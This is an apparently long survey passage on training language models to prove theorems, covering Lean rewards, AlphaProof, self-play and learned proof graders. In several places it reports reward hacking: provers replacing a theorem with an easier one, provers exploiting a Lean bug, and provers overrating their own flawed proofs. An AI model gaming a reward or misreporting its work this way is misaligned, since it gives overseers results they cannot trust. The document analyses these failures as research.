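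*Kimina-Prover Preview* (Li, 2025), from the Numina and Kimi teams, describes a prover that takes this further by mixing informal reasoning with fragments of Lean code. To teach it this style, the teams collected complete formal proofs with their written counterparts and had general models reconstruct the reasoning in between. They then trained a general model with 72 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. The prover solved 52.9% of miniF2F with one attempt per problem, 68.9% with 32 and 80.7% with 8,192. The gains on the small Kimina models above are better evidence about the effect of Lean's reward, because they come from comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

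### Repairing a proof from Lean's error messages

When Lean rejects a proof, it reports where the error is and what went wrong, for example that a tactic left a goal unsolved. A reward of 0 conveys none of this. Goedel-Prover-V2 puts Lean's messages into the model's next prompt, which asks for a corrected proof. Half of its reinforcement-learning tasks were corrections of this kind.

The 32-billion model proved 88.1% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts each, and 90.4% when it could revise each failed attempt twice. Allowing revisions also raised the number of PutnamBench problems it solved from 43 to 57. The miniF2F comparison overstates the benefit of revision, since 32 attempts with two revisions each can mean up to 96 proofs. Without revisions, the model reached 89.8% with 64 attempts and 90.5% with 128. So on miniF2F, revision did about as well as a similar number of fresh attempts.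 It probably needed less computation, because an attempt and both its revisions had to fit within 40,000 tokens, while a fresh attempt alone could use 30,000.

A second experiment isolates the value of Lean's messages much better. Lin and colleagues allowed up to five revisions and compared the normal system with one that did not show the model the specific errors. The version without the messages did significantly worse, although it could revise just as often. With the messages, 32 attempts solved 92.7% of the problems on average, against 92.2% for 8,192 fresh attempts. The difference is only about one problem, but the model wrote at most 192 proofs per problem, counting revisions.

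Leanabell-Prover-V2 has the model repair its proof while it is still reasoning. The model writes Lean code, a program runs Lean and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there. Ji and colleagues applied this to two 7-billion-parameter provers and raised their miniF2F scores from 67.2% to 70.4% and from 76.2% to 78.2%, with 128 attempts per problem. They had first trained both models on a few thousand examples that included corrections by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model rather than from training with a reward based on Lean's results.

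Repair works best when any valid proof is acceptable. Gu and colleagues also tried repair on failed attempts to shorten proofs. Goedel-Prover-V2 repaired 62% of the failures on miniF2F, but even after a clean-up program removed useless steps, fewer than 5% of the repaired proofs were shorter than the shortest one they already had. The error messages help the model produce a proof that Lean accepts, and the easiest way to do that is often to add steps.

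### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

Longer proofs have more steps that can fail. If each step is correct with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a 20-step proof succeeds 36% of the time and a 100-step proof only 0.6% of the time. Ten attempts at the 100-step proof give a 6% chance of at least one success. If we instead split the theorem into five lemmas of 20 steps each and make ten attempts at each lemma, the chance of proving all five is 94% for the same total number of steps, but somebody has to find the right lemmas first.

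In Lean, a `sorry` can stand in for each missing piece. Here is a sketch for the school exercise about *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 from the discussion of translation:

```lean
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h1 : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by sorry
  have h2 : 0 ≤ (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by sorry
  rw [h1]
  exact h2
```

Each `have` introduces an intermediate claim, and the last two lines combine them. A prover can work on the two gaps separately. The tactic `ring`, which proves polynomial identities, fills the first gap. The second follows because neither factor is negative. If the sketch had contained the wrong factorization, (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², no prover could have filled the first gap.

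Ren and colleagues at DeepSeek used sketches like this to produce training data. They prompted DeepSeek-V3, a general model, to reason about a problem in prose and then write the sketch, and a prover with 7 billion parameters tried to fill the gaps. They selected problems that the small prover could not solve whole but whose lemmas it had all proved. Joining the pieces into complete proofs and attaching DeepSeek-V3's reasoning gave them only hundreds of examples. They trained a 671-billion-parameter model on these and a much larger set of ordinary accepted proofs, then trained it further using GRPO, with a reward of 1 if Lean accepted a proof and 0 if it did not.

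During that last stage, the model's proofs often drifted away from the lemmas in its own plan. DeepSeek therefore added a penalty early in training for proofs that left out planned lemmas, so Lean's verdict was not the only training signal. Ren and colleagues report that the penalty improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems. Their main comparisons are between versions and modes of the finished model, so they don't show how much Lean's reward or the lemmas contributed. The combination of DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover solved 90.2% of miniF2F's validation problems, close to the big model's 91.0%. This is evidence that splitting theorems into lemmas helps to find proofs, but because the validation problems were part of the training material, it is little evidence of how well the model handles new problems.

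The lemmas in DeepSeek's sketches came from a general model. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* finds that reinforcement learning can train a prover to choose lemmas itself. When ordinary reinforcement learning stops improving the prover, working through lemmas restarts progress, because the model explores more widely and each lemma it proposes becomes a new, often easier, training problem. This addresses GRPO's weakness on hard theorems, where the model learns nothing if all 32 attempts fail, because it may still be able to prove some of the lemmas. The study reports that models trained this way, even with 7 billion parameters, need fewer samples than provers that write whole proofs.

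ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, got much further with a system that combined a trained prover with heavy computation on each problem. *Seed-Prover* presented it in July 2025. Lin and colleagues report that it solved 331 PutnamBench problems, against 86 for Goedel-Prover-V2 and 47 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, but they add that the amount of computation it used is unclear and probably much larger than theirs. The score is impressive for the whole system, but it is poor evidence about the training because we can't separate the model's skill from the amount of search.

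Its successor checks proofs lemma by lemma. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) argues that this is a sensible middle course, because step-by-step provers call Lean too often and whole-proof provers call it too rarely. A separate model turns a written proof into a Lean sketch, and an agent then works on the pieces. ByteDance trained the sketching model with rubric-based reinforcement learning, which scores each sketch against a list of criteria. This signal differs from the kernel's, which can confirm that a sketch with gaps is well formed but not that it is a good plan. A badly chosen score could waste a lot of computation, but the danger is limited because Lean still has to accept the finished proof.

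Rewarding only correctness also does nothing to keep proofs short. Gu and colleagues point out that Seed-Prover's proof of the first problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is 4,357 lines of Lean long and has 16 times as many characters as the natural-language version. Their system cut one machine-written proof of a Putnam problem from 1,097 tokens to 76. Short proofs may also make better training data. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained on shortened proofs scored 2% higher on miniF2F than one trained on the originals.

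### Rewarding single tactics

With a reward of 1 or 0, a proof that goes wrong in its last line gets the same score as one that is nonsense from the start. Lean's output distinguishes the two, because Lean processes every tactic and records which ones cause errors. Kim and Yun tested whether this information improves training. They used 10,000 examples and two provers with 7 billion parameters, STP-Lean and a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 that they had trained further on proofs from the same source. Neither prover reasons in prose before writing a proof.

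The model wrote four proofs for each statement, and each proof received the usual GRPO advantage. Kim and Yun then added a second advantage for each tactic. A tactic scored 1 if Lean accepted the whole proof. In a failed proof, a tactic scored −0.05 if it came before the first error and −0.10 from the first error onward. The tactic's advantage was this score minus the share of the four proofs that Lean accepted.

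Suppose one of the four proofs passes Lean's check. A quarter have succeeded, as in the earlier example, so the ordinary advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. Each tactic in the successful proof gets an extra 1 − 0.25 = +0.75. In a failed proof, a sound tactic gets an extra −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30, and one at or after the first error gets −0.35. If all four proofs fail, the ordinary advantages are zero, but the tactics still get −0.05 or −0.10. The model can therefore learn from groups that provide no training signal under plain GRPO, although it learns only what to avoid.

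Two details of the method mattered:

- First-error propagation. Lean may find nothing wrong with a tactic that comes after an error, but the model wrote that tactic as the continuation of a broken proof, so Kim and Yun count it as wrong too. Without this rule, STP-Lean's miniF2F score with 64 attempts fell from 59.2% to 58.2%.
- First-token credit. The extra advantage applies only to the first token of each tactic, normally the keyword, such as `apply` or `have`, that commits the proof to a particular move. Spreading it over all the tokens of the tactic gave 57.8%, and putting it on the last token gave 57.5%.

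The table shows results on miniF2F and on the test half of ProofNet, a set of 371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks. "Proof reward" is ordinary GRPO in which the only signal is whether Lean accepts the whole proof.

| Model and test | Attempts | Before | Proof reward | Proof and tactic rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, miniF2F | 32 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 57.1% |
| | 64 | 56.7% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
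| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 32 | 17.2% | 17.4% | 18.6% |
| | 64 | 19.1% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, miniF2F | 32 | 54.9% | 55.3% | 56.3% |
| | 64 | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 32 | 16.8% | 16.8% | 17.6% |
| | 64 | 17.7% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

Training with tactic rewards did better than training with the proof reward alone in seven of the eight rows. The exception is STP-Lean on ProofNet with 64 attempts, where neither kind of training helped. The consistency is encouraging, but the improvements are small. The largest is 1.4 points, or about three problems, and repeated runs of the same test often differed by half a point or more.

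It is also doubtful how much of the gain comes from knowing which tactic failed. In the example above, a sound tactic and a faulty one in the same failed proof differ by only 0.05, and both are far below any tactic in a successful proof. When Kim and Yun gave all tactics in failed proofs the same penalty, STP-Lean scored 57.7% on miniF2F with 32 attempts and 58.7% with 64, about as good as the full method. Most of the benefit on miniF2F may therefore come from putting extra weight on the first word of every tactic. On ProofNet, the equal penalty lowered the score by about a point, so locating the error seems to help there, though a point is only about two problems.

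Ji and colleagues also tried a structured reward based on Lean's detailed feedback, but got no useful results. Their models reason at length before and between pieces of code, which may explain the difference, since a poor choice of tactic could come from prose that Lean doesn't check. Kim and Yun leave open how to design such rewards for models that reason at length.

### Specialized provers and general models in late 2026

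The scores above are now mostly of historical interest. The best open provers had few miniF2F problems left to solve by August 2025, miniF2F and ProofNet both contain faulty statements, and some provers of the period exploited a bug in Lean. More importantly, general models have since learned to write Lean well. When DeepSeek built DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in early 2025, it used DeepSeek-V3 only to write proof sketches, because general models struggled to produce complete formal proofs. Later that year, Hilbert, a system discussed in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, still paired a general model for the mathematics with a specialized one for the Lean code.

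By the autumn of 2026, a general model could do both jobs. Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, and GPT-6 Astra silently corrected a false argument while translating it into Lean. None of the 2025 provers described here has a result on the scale of the Fermat project, and their published tests are mainly competition problems and textbook exercises.

Researchers are still developing specialized provers. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) cites two newer ones, OProver and LongCat-Flash-Prover, both agents that use tools during a proof. It is an open question whether specialized provers still have an advantage over general models when both use the same amount of compute. Answering it would require testing both on the same theorems under that condition, and the announcements about Claude include no such test.

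General models now look like the better choice for large projects, but small provers are probably still useful for producing many routine proofs at low cost. Gu and colleagues used one this way to make the training data for their proof shortener. They extracted 307,000 nontrivial small theorems from proof sketches, and the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 145,000 of them.

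## Translation, self-play and variants as sources of training problems

Lean can check as many proof attempts as a developer has the compute to run, but each attempt needs a formal statement to prove, and people have written few such statements. miniF2F, ProofNet and PutnamBench together contain only about 1,500. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) says this shortage has held back machine learning in formal languages, and that models working in ordinary prose have orders of magnitude more data.

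The statements also have to be of the right difficulty, because a model trained by GRPO learns nothing from a statement it proves on every attempt or on none. A fixed collection becomes less useful as training goes on, because the model ends up proving some statements every time and the rest never. Dong and Ma (2025) observe in *STP* that both expert iteration and reinforcement learning quickly plateau because correct proofs are scarce.

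To illustrate the problem, *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) describes a training set of 100 known theorems plus Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A prover could improve until it had proved all 100 theorems, but then it would stop improving, because the conjecture is so much harder that a slightly better prover would fail on it as completely as a slightly worse one.

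### AlphaProof's translated problems

To create training problems for its AlphaProof system, Google DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate existing problems from prose into Lean statements. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, published in Nature in November 2025, describes the company's methods. According to the DAIR.AI Academy's summary of the paper, the translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements. Having several versions of a problem is useful because one may be right where another is wrong, and different versions may need different proofs.

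AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. In chess, AlphaZero's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search uses both to explore promising lines of play, and the network then trains on the results. AlphaProof's network, which has 3 billion parameters, suggests Lean tactics instead of moves, and a complete proof counts as a win.

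Unlike a move in a game, a tactic in a proof can split the goal into several smaller ones that all need proofs. For example, we can show that *n*² + *n* is even by treating even and odd *n* separately, but a proof for even *n* alone doesn't establish the theorem. AlphaProof's search therefore uses an AND-OR tree, in which only one of the tactics tried on a goal has to work, but every smaller goal that tactic creates must be proved.

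The training loop works as follows:

1. A component called the matchmaker picks a statement and decides how much computation to spend on it.
2. AlphaProof searches for a proof of the statement or of its negation.
3. Lean checks whatever the search finds.
4. The network trains on the verified proofs, which improves later searches.

Trying to disprove statements matters because many mistranslations are false, and failed attempts to prove a statement don't show that it is false. Once AlphaProof has proved the negation, it can stop working on the statement and learn from the disproof, which is itself a correct proof. DeepMind ran this loop on millions of problems in the weeks before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

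### Training on variants of a single problem

When every attempt at a hard problem fails, AlphaProof generates many variants of the problem and trains on them. DeepMind calls this test-time reinforcement learning, because the network keeps training after it has received the test problem. Rute (2024) relays, on the Lean community's forum, examples that DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli gave in a podcast. If a problem concerns all numbers, AlphaProof might first try to prove the claim for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some bound.

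Some variants are easy enough to prove, and the techniques that work on them may also work on the original. The method is fair because AlphaProof generates the variants itself and isn't given a solution. But it trains a network specially for each hard problem, so its scores aren't comparable with those of a fixed model that makes 32 attempts.

In *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, this method raised the share of problems solved by 15 percentage points over extensive search alone. That is a large gain, but it is due to the variants only to the extent that the plain search used a similar amount of computation.

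At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Two prominent mathematicians gave all four solutions full marks. The total of 28 points out of 42 earned a silver-medal score, one point below the threshold for gold.

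Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas DeepMind's systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, which limits the comparison. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, so the result is not evidence of how well the automatic translator works.

Some of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions such that...". For these, another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, used Python to help generate hundreds of candidate answers, according to a passage from the Nature paper quoted in Wieser (2025), *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*. The candidates included the correct answer in every case. Guessing is safe here because Lean will not accept a proof that a wrong answer is right.

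Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, and weak translation may be part of the reason. On a representative set of Olympiad problems, the translator succeeded on its first try 60% of the time overall, but 81.3% in algebra and 76.9% in number theory, so it must have done much worse in the remaining subjects. If combinatorics was among them, AlphaProof had fewer good combinatorics problems to practice on. Combinatorics may also be harder to prove in Lean, and the Olympiad result is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

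### Models that write their own problems

AlphaProof still depended on a million problems that people had written. The Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), by Dong and Ma, generates new ones using a single language model as both conjecturer and prover. As *LeanConjecturer* (2025) describes the method, the conjecturer proposes statements that the current prover can barely prove. The prover attempts them and trains on its successes by expert iteration, and the results also train the conjecturer to choose better statements. As the prover improves, a statement must be harder to count as barely provable.

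In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) study when self-play can work. They model theorems as points in a network, with links between theorems of similar meaning. Their conjecturer takes random steps from proved theorems to their neighbors. They prove that if the network is well connected, the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially. But if only a few links connect one area of mathematics to the rest, the conjecturer may take a long time to leave that area.

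Chen and Li note that conjecturers in practice tend to produce artificially complex theorems of little fundamental interest. We should expect this when conjecturers are rewarded for difficulty. For example, expanding a huge algebraic expression may be barely within a prover's reach, but the prover learns little from its hundredth such expansion. *LeanConjecturer* reports two more problems with STP. Its conjectures cluster around a few topics even when they start from varied statements, and training can be unstable because the data keep changing. Chen and Li propose a measure of how diverse the conjectures are and a conjecturer that tries to increase it.

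STP produced a better prover than some of its contemporaries. *GAR* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that STP's prover proved 56.15% of the miniF2F test problems with 128 attempts each, against 50.00% for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. On ProofNet the scores were much closer, at 19.5% and 18.2%. The two provers differed in more than their source of problems, so this comparison doesn't measure the benefit of self-play.

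### A composer that competes with the prover

GAR, short for Generative Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, separates the two roles. One model, the composer, takes two problems in prose from a collection of about 793,000 and combines them into a harder one. A translator writes the new problem in Lean, and a prover makes 16 attempts at it. If a share *p* of the attempts succeeds, the composer's reward is

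(1 − *p*)(1 − *m*) if *p* > 0, and 0 if *p* = 0

where *m* is the share of attempts in which the prover tried to change the statement. Leaving *m* aside, a problem that the prover solves once in 16 attempts earns the composer 0.94, one that it solves half the time earns 0.5, and one that it always solves or never solves earns nothing.

The composer's average reward is highest for problems that are hard but clearly within the prover's reach. If the prover has a true chance *q* of success on each attempt, the average reward is (1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)¹⁶. This peaks at 0.78 when *q* is about 17%, and falls to 0.5 at *q* = 50%. Almost impossible problems earn little on average, only 0.14 at *q* = 1%, because the prover usually fails all 16 times.

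The prover trains by GRPO on the problems that it solved in at least one and at most half of its attempts. Its basic reward is 1, reduced to 0.5 if it altered the statement. This penalty addresses a form of reward hacking, in which a prover replaces the theorem with a simpler one and proves that instead. Wang and colleagues chose a mild penalty because a complete ban might also discourage useful self-correction. When they trained without any penalty, the share of statements that the prover altered at least once in 16 attempts rose from 43% to 74%. With the penalty it stayed below 40%. (In the final tests, any proof that altered the statement counted as a failure.)

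The main experiment compared several ways of giving the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 three more rounds of training. All the scores are for the 244 miniF2F test problems, with 32 attempts each:

| Further training | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.87% | 190 |
| GRPO on a fixed problem set | 77.46% | 189 |
| GAR with an untrained composer | 77.87% | 190 |
| GAR with a composer that rewrites one problem instead of combining two | 75.41% | 184 |
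| Full GAR | 80.33% | 196 |

Full GAR solved seven more problems than training on a fixed set, which is encouraging because both methods had the same sampling budget. The composer also seems to need its own training. But the differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them, and Wang and colleagues give only one score for each method. GAR also raised the score of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 7-billion-parameter model from 70.49% to 74.18% on miniF2F and from 22.58% to 25.81% on ProofNet. On PutnamBench, the model solved 24 problems instead of 22. Each training run took about 140 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, which is little computation by the standards of the field.

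The composer's problems got harder. In samples of 50 per round, the original prover's average success rate fell from 29% to 8% over five rounds, while the GAR-trained prover's settled at a little over 20%. Some of what the GAR-trained prover learned may have been how to handle this particular composer's problems, which would help explain why the gains on standard tests were modest.

### Filtering out bad translations

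Automatically translated statements need a filter, and the one that takes the least compute is checking that they compile. This removes statements that misuse Lean's syntax or refer to something undefined, but not those that compile and differ in meaning from the original. GAR applies only this check to its translations before the prover starts work. It later drops the statements that the prover never proves, which removes false ones along with true ones that are too hard.

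Trying to disprove statements, as AlphaProof does, catches many of the false ones. Suppose a translator makes *n* a natural number in the identity (*n* − 1) + 1 = *n*. Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 for natural numbers, so the left side is 1 when *n* = 0, and the statement is false. A prover can find this counterexample easily. But the same convention can make a statement trivial. "If *a* ≥ *b*, then *a* − *b* ≥ 0" is true for all natural numbers in Lean, even without its assumption, so no attempt to disprove it will succeed.

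Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem, since anything follows from them. A prover can look for them by trying to prove `False` from the assumptions alone. The statement is worthless if it succeeds, but the assumptions may still contradict each other even if it fails.

The remaining filters compare meanings. In back-translation, a model translates the formal statement back into prose, and a person or program compares the result with the original. A model can also compare the formal statement directly with the original. Judging translations this way is easier than grading hard proofs because far more of the translations are correct. If 60% of translations are faithful and the judge is as accurate as the 95% grader described earlier, about 97% of the translations it accepts will be faithful. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the translator and accepts half of the unfaithful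 translations, that figure drops to 74%.

The number of unfaithful statements that get into training is much less clear. AlphaProof's 60% success rate is for Olympiad problems, while the 80 million training statements cover a much wider range of difficulty. The results for GAR do not measure how many of its translations were faithful.

### Why an unfaithful statement can still be useful

Wang and colleagues unintentionally provide a good example with a proof that their trained model found and the original model did not. The proof solves an exercise about primitive roots. A number is a primitive root modulo a prime *p* if its powers give every nonzero remainder on division by *p*. For example, 3 is a primitive root modulo 7 because its powers leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The exercise is to show that if *p* = 4*t* + 1, then *a* is a primitive root exactly when −*a* is. The condition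 on *p* matters. The prime 7 does not satisfy it, and −3 is not a primitive root modulo 7 because its powers leave only the remainders 4, 2 and 1.

The formal version uses Mathlib's `IsPrimitiveRoot a p`, which means that *p* is the smallest positive exponent at which *a* gives 1. In the exercise, that exponent should be *p* − 1. No number modulo *p* meets Mathlib's condition. By Fermat's little theorem, *a*^*p* always equals *a*, so if *a*^*p* = 1, then *a* = 1 and the smallest exponent is 1, not *p*. Both sides of the formal "if and only if" are therefore always false, which makes the statement true for every prime, including 7. Back-translation could easily miss this error, because the natural reading of `IsPrimitiveRoot a p` is "*a* is a primitive root modulo *p*".

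The model's written plan also gets the definition wrong and includes the false claim that changing *a* to −*a* preserves multiplication. The Lean proof instead derives the contradictory statements *a*^*p* = 1 and *a*¹ ≠ 1, and leaves the rest to automatic tactics.

This statement is useless as a test item, because anyone who counts it as solved will credit the model with a number theory exercise it did not do. In training, though, the reward only has to be correct for the statement the model was given. Here the formal statement is true and the proof is valid, so the reward is correct, and the model gets practice with Fermat's little theorem, Mathlib's definitions and proof by contradiction, all of which it can use elsewhere. A translation that accidentally changes a problem into a different but sensible one may be just as good for training as the original.

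This tolerance has limits. A model learns nothing from trivial statements once it can prove them every time, and false ones waste computation unless the prover disproves them. If a large share of statements contain hidden contradictions, the model could also learn to look for flaws in the translation before trying the mathematics. Researchers could test the effect of these flaws directly by training one copy of a prover on carefully checked translations and another on the same number of unchecked ones, then comparing them on problems whose formal statements experts had verified.

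## Training experiments with models that grade written proofs

Most mathematics exists only in prose. A developer who trains with a learned grader can use that prose directly, without the translations and library definitions that Lean requires. Written proofs are also shorter than Lean proofs because the writer can skip routine steps, and models' training data contains far more of them.

Rewarding correct final answers doesn't teach a model to write proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained this way still often write invalid proofs, and often call a wrong proof valid even when its flaws are obvious. For *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), an experienced evaluator read proofs by one such model and found circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications. Training a model to write better proofs requires a grader that reads and scores them.

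### How DeepSeek trained its grader

DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek published in November 2025, is probably the best-documented large model trained on written proofs. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 proof problems from contests on the website Art of Problem Solving. An existing model wrote proofs and revised them several times, and mathematicians scored a sample on a scale with three levels:

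- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof in which every step is justified
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof with fatal errors or critical gaps.

The grader learned from these scores through reinforcement learning. It reads a problem and a proof, but no reference solution, then lists the faults it finds and gives a score *s*′. If the experts gave the proof a score of *s*, the grader's reward is 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|. The reward is 1 when the two scores match and 0 when the grader gives a perfect score to a proof the experts scored 0.

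Under this formula, a grader that gives a flawed proof the right low score gets the full reward even if the fault it reports doesn't exist. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults the grader reports are real and justify its score. Experts rated a set of the grader's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their ratings. DeepSeek then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score based on a nonexistent fault could earn nothing.

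After this change, the average rating of the grader's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. The ratings came from the meta-verifier, so part of the rise may only show that the grader had learned to get high ratings from it. Better objections are useful even if the scores don't improve, because the prover uses them to revise its proofs.

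### Rewarding the prover for admitting mistakes

When Shao and colleagues asked a prover to write a proof and judge it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the grader easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the reward. The prover writes a proof, then an evaluation in the grader's format with a score of its own. Its reward is

*R* = 0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − |*s*′ − *s*|)*m*

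where *s* is now the grader's score for the proof, *s*′ is the prover's own score, and *m* is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-evaluation. With *m* = 1, the possible rewards are:

| Grader's score | Prover claims 1 | Prover claims 0.5 | Prover claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A prover that writes a worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if it grades the proof as worthless and 0 if it grades it as perfect. A good proof receives at least 0.76, so the prover would get less reward by deliberately writing a bad proof and grading it accurately.

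The formula requires little caution, though. Suppose a proof is either perfect or worthless, and the prover assigns probability *q* to its being perfect. Claiming a score of 1 adds 0.24*q* to the prover's expected reward, and claiming 0 adds 0.24(1 − *q*). The prover therefore maximizes its expected reward by calling the proof perfect whenever *q* is above one half, a lower threshold than most mathematicians would accept for publishing a proof.

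The reward also measures honesty by agreement with the grader, so an error the grader misses distorts both parts of the reward. If the grader misses a fatal error and gives the proof a 1, a prover that reports the error gets 0.76, while one that doesn't report it can get 1.00.

### Using more computation to replace expert labels

As the prover improved, its remaining errors became subtler and experts took longer to find them. DeepSeek therefore automated the labeling. The grader analyzes each new proof many times. When an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks that analysis several times, and the majority result decides whether the fault is real. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is confirmed, it gets a 1. DeepSeek discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

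This procedure replaced human labels completely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that it agreed well with experts in quality checks, but they give no figure.

The method relies on the fact that it is easier to confirm an error than to find one. If each analysis has a 10% chance of detecting a certain error, independently of the others, at least one of 64 analyses will detect it 99.9% of the time. But if the grader never recognizes that kind of error, more analyses won't help. The procedure then labels the proof correct, and training on that label reinforces the grader's tendency to miss the error. Having experts regularly mark a sample of proofs would guard against this, so removing the experts entirely looks like the riskiest part of the method.

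### Contest results and who marked them

For the contest problems, DeepSeek added a large search over candidate proofs. The model starts by writing 64 proofs of a problem and 64 analyses of each proof. It then pairs each of the 64 best proofs with 8 analyses and writes a revised proof for every pair. It repeats this step until a proof passes all 64 gradings, up to a limit of 16 rounds. This can produce more than 8,000 proofs of one problem, and over half a million gradings if every proof is graded 64 times.

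The model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. At the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90.

DeepSeek had mathematical experts mark the final proofs, so the scores don't depend on the learned grader, but they aren't official contest marks. The two 2024 contests had been over for about a year, so their solutions may have been in the training data.

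Encouragingly, the proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 gradings, and when the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof. However, the three contests have only 24 problems in total, and research proofs are much longer.

Shao and colleagues also compared the model with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, and it scored higher than both in every category. DeepSeek's own grader was the only one used, which favors DeepSeek's model because it was trained to score well with that grader.

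### How much the reward adds

DeepSeek's contest scores depend on a strong base model, the training and a huge search, so they don't show how much the grader's reward contributed. That contribution is easier to study in QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model with a fully public recipe.

Qu and colleagues gathered about 5,000 olympiad-style problems. For each one, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme that awards up to 7 points for specified milestones and lists common mistakes that earn nothing. A smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, then scored the attempts against the scheme. This is easier than the task DeepSeek's grader had, because the scheme describes what a solution should contain. However, nobody can write a reliable scheme for an unsolved problem.

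The model first imitated 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, including incorrect ones, and then trained by GRPO with 16 attempts per problem. During this stage it also practiced continuing from summaries of its earlier work. The table gives average grades on two sets of proof problems, IMO-ProofBench and ProofBench:

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.4% | 19.5% |
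| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% |
| With a large search added | 56.9% | 62.6% |

Reinforcement learning raised the ProofBench score by almost 12 points but barely changed the IMO-ProofBench score, which imitation had already nearly doubled. On IMO-ProofBench, the search used about 22 times as much text per problem and raised the score more than reinforcement learning did.

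Gemini 3 Pro graded these tests, so the gains can't come only from the model exploiting quirks of GPT-OSS-20B. Gemini also wrote the marking schemes used in training, so the two graders aren't fully independent.

An evaluator on the team read a sample of the proofs and agreed with Gemini's grades on most problems, though Gemini was sometimes slightly more generous. The one large disagreement was over a computation-heavy proof for an IMO geometry problem, which the evaluator rejected because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps. Qu and colleagues don't consider this deliberate reward hacking, since other models try similar approaches. But reward hacking doesn't require intent, and if graders tend to pass long calculations with a mistake in the middle, training will favor such proofs.

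### How often graders agree with experts

Google DeepMind built ProofAutoGrader for IMO-Bench, the collection that includes IMO-ProofBench. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 between the grader's scores and those of experts. These figures don't rule out consistent over-marking, since a grader that gave every proof one point too many would have a correlation of exactly 1. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) adds that the grader can be less accurate on AI-written proofs, the only kind a grader has to score during training. In that paper's tests, however, blind marks from IMO medalists and mathematicians were highly consistent with the automatic ones.

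A fairly small model also seems able to learn grading from expert labels. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) presents more than 5,000 AI-written proofs with human verdicts. After training on them, a model with 8 billion parameters judged proofs as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and nearly as well as GPT-5, the best model tested.

The rate at which a grader accepts wrong proofs matters more for training than its correlation with expert grades. We can calculate that rate from the results in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), in which three inexpensive models judged 435 AI-written proofs without marking schemes. Experts had passed 94 and failed 341.

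| Rule for accepting a proof | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three judges agree | 77 of 94 (82%) | 21 of 341 (6%) | 79% |
| All three judges agree | 55 of 94 (59%) | 7 of 341 (2%) | 89% |

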